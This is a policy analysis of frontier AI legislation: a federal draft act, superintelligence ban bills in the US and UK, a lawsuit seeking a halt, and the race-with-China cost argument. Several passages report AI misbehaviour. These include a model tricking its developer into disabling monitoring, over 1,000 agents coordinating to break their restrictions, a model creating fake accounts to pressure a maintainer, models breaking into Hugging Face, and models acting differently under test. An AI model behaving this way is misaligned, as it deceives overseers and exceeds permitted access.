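- An incident can be reportable even if nobody has suffered harm.
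- A catastrophe need not come from a single incident.
- Licensed auditors would examine large developers every six months, and judge whether their safeguards are adequate as well as whether they have obeyed the rules.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out deception. A model that tricked its developer into switching off its monitoring would not automatically qualify, though it could under the state laws. The omission is strange because people who worry about loss of control worry about exactly this behaviour. Adding one line to the definition would fix it.

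Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had publicly proposed. His main argument is that if AI becomes a grave threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government could build up the staff and legal powers to respond, and doing so would take more than a few months. The draft would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, and put it in charge of licensing auditors. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for companies' frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a few vague pages.

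Yet Bullock opposes the draft as written, because for three years it would also preempt any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He would accept replacing the three state safety laws with stronger federal ones. But he expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots for children could be preempted if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. A Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted too.

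He is more worried about preemption's effect on future laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so preemption could freeze the rules of 2026 while the models keep improving. A supporter could answer that preemption would expire after three years, and that a developer shouldn't have to satisfy fifty legislatures. That is a fair point about the future, but the current state laws share their main definitions almost word for word and differ mostly in reporting deadlines, filings and the Illinois audit.

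The draft has other weaknesses. A developer might be free to ignore an auditor's finding that its safeguards are inadequate. The draft would protect employees who report a violation of federal AI law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law, which might include the escape in the example. The whole scheme would also depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Some Democrats rejected the draft as too weak, and their party's House commission on AI said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replies that few other bills attempt as much.

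Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal addresses loss of control by requiring developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. By early December Congress had enacted neither that proposal nor the Great American AI Act, which in July was still a discussion draft without the backing of either party's leaders. Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan wanted oversight, but the Democratic majorities that take over in January will have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for oversight.

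## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

The three American state laws would let a company build a superintelligence as long as it published a safety framework and followed it. Supporters of a ban want nobody to build one. Such a ban is hard to write because it has to define something that doesn't exist yet and stop people before they finish building it.

### Three proposals

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence petition of October 2025 asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the US Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The non-profit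 ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains.

The table draws on the institute's press release (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026), Stan's account of the American bill's text (*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026), and the British draft itself (ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*).

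| | Statement | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence means | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | AI that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can defeat or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police |
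| Prohibited acts | Developing it | Developing or deploying it, plus a temporary pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Developing it deliberately or recklessly, deploying or operating it, and automating AI research |
| When the ban would end | When both conditions hold | Never | No end date |
| Maximum penalty for a person | None | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | None | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus daily fines |
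| Enforcing body | None | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary |
| Status | Petition | Introduced in September 2026 | Introduced in September 2026 |

Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it would only require adequate safety measures first. The bills go further, since neither sets conditions under which a safe superintelligence would become legal, and Congress or Parliament would have to repeal the law to allow one. Someone could therefore sign the statement and consistently oppose both bills.

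The American pause would start immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The software developer Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, takes the "corporate death penalty" to mean that a court could dissolve the company.

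The British draft would let the Home Secretary send inspectors into a laboratory and suspend its work. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. After a conviction, the court would have to order the model confiscated and, normally, destroyed. The draft also binds the Crown, so a secret government project would be illegal.

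Neither bill is likely to become law soon. When Sanders and Casar introduced theirs, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January, but unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on these risks, praised Sanders and Casar but asked for "a more measured approach".

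Bills from individual MPs very rarely pass in Britain, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government won't support Sobel's bill, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who back ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but some of them may want rules short of a ban.

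### Would the definitions cover AI that is already on sale?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Read literally, that definition probably covered AI already on sale. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. AGI means roughly human-level AI, so a ban using the summary's definition would have covered it as well as superintelligence.

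The bill's text, released on 23 September, sets a higher bar by requiring a system to beat human performance, not just match it, in most domains or tasks. But the wording that Stan reports still doesn't specify which humans to compare it with. Some models on sale might qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, but none would if it is with the best expert in each field. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform all humans.

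Ganglani thinks no existing model meets the American definition, since even the best ones fail at tasks a competent intern can do. Those failures don't prove the claim, because a system could fail at some easy tasks and still beat people at most tasks. A court would also need a list of tasks to count, and whether a model met the definition might depend on whether mathematics appeared on the list as one task or fifty.

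Three examples show how much depends on the wording.

| System | Statement | American summary | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A present-day model that beats most people at many tasks | No | Probably | Depends on which humans | Only if it could defeat the authorities |
| A system that is superhuman in mathematics alone | No | No | No | Only if, for example, it could break military encryption |
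| A large team of agents, each below human level | Perhaps, if the team counts as one AI | Perhaps, for the same reason | Perhaps, for the same reason | Perhaps, for the same reason |

The team of agents is the most worrying case. A company might get superhuman work from thousands of ordinary agents, just as an aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages in July 2026 and worked together to break the restrictions on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A law that judged each agent separately would not account for what they could do together.

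The British draft defines an AI system as something that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which is broad enough to include a team of agents. But it doesn't explicitly count agents working together as one system. A defence lawyer would certainly point out the omission, which legislators could fix by adding one sentence.

Definitions based on danger have a different weakness. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. A rule that depends on that outcome can't apply until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Both bills avoid the crudest form of this mistake because they cover systems based on what they can do rather than what they have done.

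But proving what a system can do would be very difficult. A British prosecutor would have to convince a jury that a system could defeat the armed forces without a real-world test. Simulations might help, but models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. The draft also leaves open whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. If one is enough, a hacking tool that only helped criminals evade the police might count as a superintelligence if it could do enough damage.

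Ganglani worries that the American bill's danger test would cover a narrow model that can design a pathogen. That reading seems too broad, because the system must be able both to plan the destruction of humanity and to carry it out. A model that only gives a person instructions couldn't carry it out. Still, people who could face 20 years in prison need to know which systems the bill covers, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand.

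### How could a ban apply before the system exists?

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* recommends regulating the dangerous precursors of AGI, much as nuclear inspectors can weigh enriched uranium long before anyone has a bomb. It calls for clear thresholds and liability for developers who cross them, whatever they intended. The bills use three kinds of precursor: computing power, dangerous abilities, and AI that improves AI.

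Computing power is the easiest to measure. The American pause applies to training runs of at least 10^25 operations, so officials could stop one before anyone knew what the model could do. But this threshold would have the same faults as Europe's identical one, and missing a dangerous model matters more in a ban. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a superintelligence that at first needed 100 times the permitted computing power could be trained within the limit after a little over four years. The limit would have to keep falling for the ban to work.

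A limit on training also doesn't restrict how many copies of a model a company runs. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit, and put 100,000 copies to work together. To prevent this, officials would have to monitor the computing power that companies use to run models as well as to train them. The British draft sets no numerical limit, but it would make major suppliers of AI computing power keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one gets and what it is for, as far as the supplier knows. Suppliers would also have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

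Limits on abilities could catch a small model that turned out to be dangerous. The British draft lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The AI has to be able to do these things independently, so a model that only advised a human hacker wouldn't count. Roll Call reports that the American bill would ban systems with certain precursor characteristics, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as only a warning sign for the new department to watch for.

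Models on sale can already deceive people. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, and many less capable models could write a convincing lie if asked. If the bill banned every system able to deceive, it would ban much of today's AI, however it defined superintelligence. If it treated that ability only as a warning sign, the department would have to decide how much deception was too much.

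The British draft has a similar problem. It treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop a superintelligence, an offence that carries up to life in prison. Suppose a start-up builds an agent to run online shops, and the agent earns enough to hire freelancers and rent servers. That fits the draft's description of acquiring financial resources. If the start-up deliberately made the agent much better at this, its engineers could in theory face life imprisonment, and the draft says that intending to produce benefits is no defence. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, and when sentencing it would have to consider each person's role. But Parliament shouldn't leave such an obvious problem for judges to fix.

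A ban on AI that improves AI would address the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. It could not undo any speed-up that has already happened, but it might keep one from escaping human control. It would not cover a superintelligence that people designed themselves. The boundary is also hard to draw, since, as Ganglani notes, software already tunes the settings of AI models automatically, which is a weak form of self-improvement.

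ControlAI's draft deals sensibly with ordinary automation. It would ban automated AI research only where AI systems influence the aims or methods and no person has approved these before each important stage. A company could therefore let software tune a model within limits that an engineer had set. But the draft doesn't say how carefully the person must review what they approve. For precursor skills, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its section on automated research has no such rule. A company might therefore stay within the law even if a manager approved 300 plans a day without reading them. Copying the phrase into that section would be a simple improvement.

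### The case for a ban

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that leading AI scientists, by contrast, are now saying there is no way in sight to control AI more intelligent than people.

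Nobody has a theory of AI that would allow such a calculation, so the lack of a reassuring one doesn't show that the risk is high. But it is a good reason to demand better evidence from the people who want to go ahead, as the 2025 statement does. Supporters also argue that people can get most of what they want from AI without superintelligence. In its press release, the institute proposes controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education.

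AI companies have promised to stop in some circumstances. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A law would bind them all, at least within one country, which would address Amodei's point that no company can slow down alone.

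Some people who work at these companies want such a law. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, supported the American bill and told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome" of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports a ban without expecting disaster. He thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that people shouldn't gamble on it.

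Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He notes that AISI can test companies' models only if the companies agree. He calls prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control of AI. That is too strong, because a British law wouldn't stop an American or Chinese company from building a superintelligence that could reach Britain. But he accepts that Britain can't solve the problem alone. The British draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, and Sanders and Casar would make such a ban an aim of American foreign policy. Any such agreement would depend on states being able to check each other's compliance.

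### What could a ban cost?

A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases that human researchers have not been able to. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year, so even a short delay to a cure could lead to many deaths. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have generally needed far less computing power than the bill's threshold. But nobody knows whether specialised tools could solve the hardest problems in medicine, and the pause would also stop work on new general models that scientists might use.

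The pause could last a long time because Congress would have to fund a new department, and officials would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies can pay far more. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked AI could end it early with weak rules. A fixed time limit would stop a president from prolonging the pause, but it would make weak regulation more likely because officials could wait for the pause to run out.

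The 2025 statement is easier to defend than the bills on this point, because its ban would delay the benefits of superintelligence only until scientists agreed on how to get them safely. A permanent ban would block those benefits even if the danger had passed, unless legislators repealed it.

A ban might also drive the work into secrecy. The largest training runs would be difficult to hide now because they need enormous amounts of chips and electricity. Hiding them would become easier if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. Secret work could be more dangerous than public work, because outside researchers couldn't examine it and staff would have fewer people to warn.

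Severe penalties could encourage secrecy in another way. If a company discovered that its new model had accidentally crossed the legal line, its executives would have to decide whether to report something that could put them in prison. The British draft would require the Home Secretary to set up a scheme so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people who had taken the required precautions from reporting accidents, and another to protect whistleblowers. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no similar scheme, and Congress should add one.

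The statement's condition of scientific consensus may never be met. Experts on opposing sides have barely changed their views after months of structured discussion, and the statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or who would decide that they do. The condition on public support is equally vague. The poll released with the statement found that most Americans wanted at least proof of safety before superintelligence is developed, but a poll is not an obvious way to decide when a law should end.

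A strict ban could outlaw experiments on very capable systems that scientists might need to do to learn how to control them. Under the British draft, it would be no defence that prohibited work was part of research with another purpose. A safety researcher who made a model better at hacking to test whether a secure system could contain it might commit an offence. Supporters can reasonably reply that nobody should build superintelligence if scientists never agree that it is safe, but this argument is weaker if the ban itself prevents scientists from gathering the evidence. An exception for licensed safety research would help, though companies would be tempted to describe much of their ordinary work as safety research.

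### Could a court order a halt?

Campaigners have also tried to stop development without a new law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

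California's unfair competition law lets a judge order a company to stop any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, so the plaintiffs don't need a law that mentions superintelligence. The executives' warnings could help them, since a company can hardly claim that nobody foresaw a danger its own chief executive had described in public. But a general warning about AI is not an admission that a particular model is unsafe.

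The plaintiffs face other obstacles. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is a problem when the main harm is a future catastrophe. The companies can also argue that California's legislature chose disclosure rules for frontier models when it passed SB 53, and that a judge shouldn't replace them with a ban. If the plaintiffs won, the judge would have to write an order specifying exactly which models the companies could not develop.

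## Do safety rules slow a country down?

In June 2026 David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, warned that the United States could lose its lead over China in AI if it overregulated. He estimated that lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). This is the race argument, which holds that safety rules would let a rival country take the lead in AI, and that this would be worse than the risk the rules reduce.

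Someone who believes AI is dangerous can still oppose safety rules because they slow a country down. Suppose the country with the best AI will also have the best weapons, hackers and factories. American rules bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones, so any delay they cause shortens the American lead. If the lead disappears, Americans will still face the danger, because a system that escapes from a laboratory in Beijing can do as much harm as one that escapes in San Francisco. A country that is ahead can also tighten its rules later, but it may never regain a lost lead.

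Leaving aside whether racing itself makes a disaster more likely, the argument depends on safety rules significantly shrinking a country's lead. Rules could do this by raising developers' costs, delaying their work, or discouraging everyone else from using AI.

Other estimates of the lead are close to Sacks's. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, said in October that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones at hacking. It estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese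 company Moonshot released in October, did about as well on three new tests as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June.

### What do the rules cost?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) estimated the cost of laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. METR and Apollo Research already run tests like those the laws encourage. He put their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumed a large company would spend $25 million on similar work. If a training run costs $25 billion, the tests add 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which campaigners were likely to ask for next.

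By Alexander's figures, the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. If safety rules raise training costs by 2 per cent, the same money buys less training, and the advantage falls to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02). He also takes a tenfold advantage to be worth one to two years. If multiplying computing power by the same factor always gains the same amount of time, the 2 per cent increase sets American developers back only three to six days.

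Some of Alexander's inputs now look too favourable. Sullivan said China makes only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. If China can therefore use 40 per cent as much computing power as the United States, the American advantage is 2.5 times, not 10. Alexander's conversion turns that into a lead of about five to ten months, which is close to what Sacks and Sullivan say, so the conversion is at least not absurd.

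His figure for training costs may also be too high. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has said that outsiders typically overestimate the computing power behind Claude models. Testing that costs $25 million would take 2.5 per cent of a $1 billion annual research budget, or 25 per cent if hidden costs made it ten times as expensive. The table shows how different costs would change the old and new estimates of the American advantage.

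| Rise in training costs | What remains of a tenfold advantage | What remains of a 2.5-fold advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 2.45 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2.3 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 25% | 8 times | 2 times | 5 to 10 weeks |

Alexander's conclusion still holds in the first two rows. The loss in the third row would be serious, but it would apply only to a fairly small frontier developer with hidden costs as high as a very large company's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the three state laws overlap substantially, so companies can also reuse much of their paperwork.

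When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring and lending. For a typical system worth €170,000, it expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 and checks to add another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of 5 to 9 per cent. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Both estimates were made before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models, so neither measures what the Act costs a frontier developer.

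### Friction inside the company

Rohit Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of Alexander's facts but not his conclusion. He argues that the direct cost of a rule can be much smaller than the friction it causes. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the lawyers slow the business by far more than that, because other people have to wait for them or change their plans. He also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI laboratories want to hire would welcome more compliance. A reader who knows many AI researchers replied that most of them want to build AI with some care and many have chosen to work at Anthropic.

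Delays caused by safety rules could matter a great deal, though they wouldn't appear in the budget for safety tests. Suppose every researcher at a laboratory loses two working days a month, about a tenth of their time, waiting for approvals. If the laboratory made a tenth less progress as a result, it would fall behind by more than a month each year and lose a six-month lead in five years.

However, Krishnan doesn't measure friction at any AI laboratory, and he acknowledges that Facebook's lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the delay. Researchers also have little to wait for under the American state laws, which don't require a company to get an official's permission to train or release a model. A company's own lawyers might still insist on approvals out of caution, depending partly on how officials interpret the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California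 implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Krishnan also argues that rules accumulate. Governments start with sensible guardrails and create an apparatus that then expands, as he thinks happened with banks after 2008 and with aviation after the September 2001 attacks. Later events partly support him. Within 15 months of SB 53, New York had passed a similar law, Illinois had added a yearly outside audit, and a California senator had introduced a much stricter bill.

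In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI would probably not have done this if it had found the law crippling, though a large company may not mind rules that burden its smaller rivals more. Governments can also loosen rules. New York cut the fines in its AI law by 90 per cent before the law took effect, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

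### What would a 30-day review cost?

Waiting for a safety review can slow developers more than the paperwork does. The voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026 give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The government can't use these reviews to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). OpenAI promptly said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

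Suppose Congress made such a review compulsory. Its cost would depend mostly on what the developer could do in the meantime.

| | Lead of 180 days | Lead of 270 days |
|---|---|---|
| All development stops for 30 days, once | 17% of the lead | 11% |
| All development stops for 30 days, three times a year | 50% of the lead each year | 33% each year |
| Only release waits for 30 days | Very little of the lead in development | Very little |

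If development stops for every review, the delays add up, and a 180-day lead would disappear in two years. If only the release has to wait, researchers can start on the next model while officials test the finished one. Each model then reaches the public a month late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. The company loses some sales and user feedback, but its research continues at nearly the same speed.

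A later release might even slow foreign rivals. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, spoke at the same Harvard event as Sullivan. He described a Chinese strategy of stealing or distilling a technology, building it at home and then selling it cheaply abroad. Distilling an AI model means using its answers to train another model, and rivals can't easily do that before the model is available.

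Developers also need to know how long they will have to wait, because they can plan for a 30-day wait much more easily than for one of unknown length. The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

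The clearest interruption of 2026 came after the government issued an export-control order on 12 June, which led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), so customers lost it for almost three weeks, nearly two-thirds as long as the voluntary review. Alexander had argued that modest rules can spare an industry harsher ones, because governments overreact when something goes wrong. The June order fits that argument fairly well, since the government had no AI safety law to use instead.

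### Rules meant to slow development

Alexander also wrote that safety campaigners' demands were too small to affect the race much. That fairly described the main American bills in 2025, but it no longer describes all of them. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill would also make developers wait a set period after last changing a model before using it to automate their research.

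Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development. They have advised one of its co-sponsors, so they know its purpose well. By Alexander's conversion, a limit that halved a company's research computing power would set it back about four to seven months, which is most or all of the American lead. The waiting period would probably cause a shorter delay. If a new model made research 20 per cent faster and the company had to wait 30 days to use it, the company would lose about six days of work at its old pace, though the loss would recur with each new model.

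A supporter of SB 27 therefore can't use Alexander's figure of 2 per cent to answer Sacks. Unlike a supporter of SB 53, they have to argue either that the slowdown is worth having or that China would slow down too.

### Who has to comply?

Alexander divides the race into computing power, models and applications, meaning the use of AI in places like factories, hospitals and armies. He thinks the United States is far ahead in the first two and that China hopes to win on the third. A country that uses a slightly worse model everywhere may gain more from AI than one that has a better model but uses it mostly to answer questions.

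This makes him more worried about laws such as the Colorado AI Act of 2024 than about SB 53. As he describes it, the Colorado law requires any institution that uses AI to make decisions about people to assess every year whether the AI discriminates. The institution also has to tell the people affected and let them appeal. These duties fall on schools, clinics and small businesses, while SB 53 places its full duties on only a few large developers.

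A small cost spread across many organisations can exceed a large cost imposed on a few developers. If ten developers each spend $25 million a year on safety tests, the total is $250 million. If 200,000 organisations each spend $5,000 on an assessment, the total is $1 billion, and some of those organisations will decide that AI isn't worth the trouble. There is little reason for rules on loss of control to impose costs this widely, since, as Alexander says, schools and hospitals don't need to check each year whether they have created a hostile superintelligence.

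Krishnan objects that legislators don't separate the two kinds of rule. He lists state measures on deepfakes, training data disclosure and telling users that a chatbot is AI, each requiring different compliance work. He is right that a company can face all of these at once, but this is mostly an argument against the other laws, since repealing SB 53 would not shorten the list much.

Rules on ordinary users of AI also have benefits missing from the race argument. A yearly assessment might stop a hospital from buying software that misjudges Black patients, and people may be more willing to use AI if they trust it. Sullivan thinks a concrete plan with guardrails could ultimately speed up innovation for this reason. Even so, someone whose main concern is losing to China should object more strongly to Colorado's approach than to California's. In public, people often object more strongly to California's.

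### Did developers slow down or leave?

SB 53 and the EU's power to fine developers have been in force for less than a year. That is too little time for a good study of their effects, but no slowdown is visible so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. This is only weak evidence that the laws don't slow progress, because most Claude models of 2026 may fall below SB 53's threshold, and progress might have been faster without the laws.

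Supporters of the race argument sometimes point to Chinese successes. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose to the top of coding leaderboards within a day of its release in July 2026, Sacks warned about American regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy for it. American safety rules can't explain much of Moonshot's success, because Congress had passed none for frontier models and California's were six months old.

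K3 was also further behind than the leaderboards suggested. AISI and its American counterpart tested K3's hacking abilities (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

Most developers would gain little by moving abroad. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers its models there, wherever it trains them, so a company can avoid the rules only by giving up its European customers. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if the rules were too strict, but it has stayed.

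Surveys of what companies intend are hard to interpret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Gilad Abiri, 2025) cites one in which 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Britain has no general AI law, so such a law cannot be their reason, and the same evidence includes shortages of talent and of capital for growing companies.

### What happened in other industries?

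Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He cites an analysis of 58 studies of environmental regulation, which found that strict but flexible rules usually raise productivity. He also credits California's requirement for zero-emission cars with creating the conditions for Tesla. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies can test new products under supervision, and it shortened the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent.

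These cases show that rules need not stifle an industry, but they are a poor guide to a race measured in months. The gains from environmental rules can take years to arrive. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's normal process, but it may still have been slower than having no process. Companies that completed its tests raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been more promising to begin with.

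Medicine illustrates the problem best. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and made other reforms. Abiri rightly takes this as evidence that common procedures, firm deadlines and enough staff can make a strict regulator much quicker. But 9.9 months is longer than Sacks's highest estimate of the American lead. A similar approval process that halted AI development could therefore use up the whole lead, even if it was as fast as the reformed agency's.

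Abiri's evidence on AI itself is thinner. IBM reports that data standards cut the time it needs to clear outside data by 58 per cent, but the standards were part of the company's own programme, not a law that officials enforced. He also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of market growth, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

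He acknowledges that bad regulation can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. In one survey, 90 per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines, although the law mainly targeted Wall Street. The state AI laws reduce this danger by imposing their full duties only on large developers.

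Opponents of regulation cite Europe most often, because it has strict digital rules and few leading technology companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, accepts that these rules burden companies, especially small ones. But she attributes most of Europe's lag in technology to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, repealing the AI Act would do little to give Europe a laboratory that could compete with OpenAI.

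### China regulates AI too

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and a content review before they offer generative AI to the public. Biden's order on AI had no comparable approval process. Yet in January 2025 Sacks complained that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously wouldn't.

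The Chinese process could be slow at first. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. That is as long as the lead Sullivan attributes to the United States. Reviews then became quicker. Eleven companies reportedly received approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks once the paperwork was standardized.

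Chinese developers quickly closed most of the gap with American ones under these rules. In a popular ranking based on which answers users prefer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This is some evidence that a country can strictly regulate the release of AI and still make fast progress.

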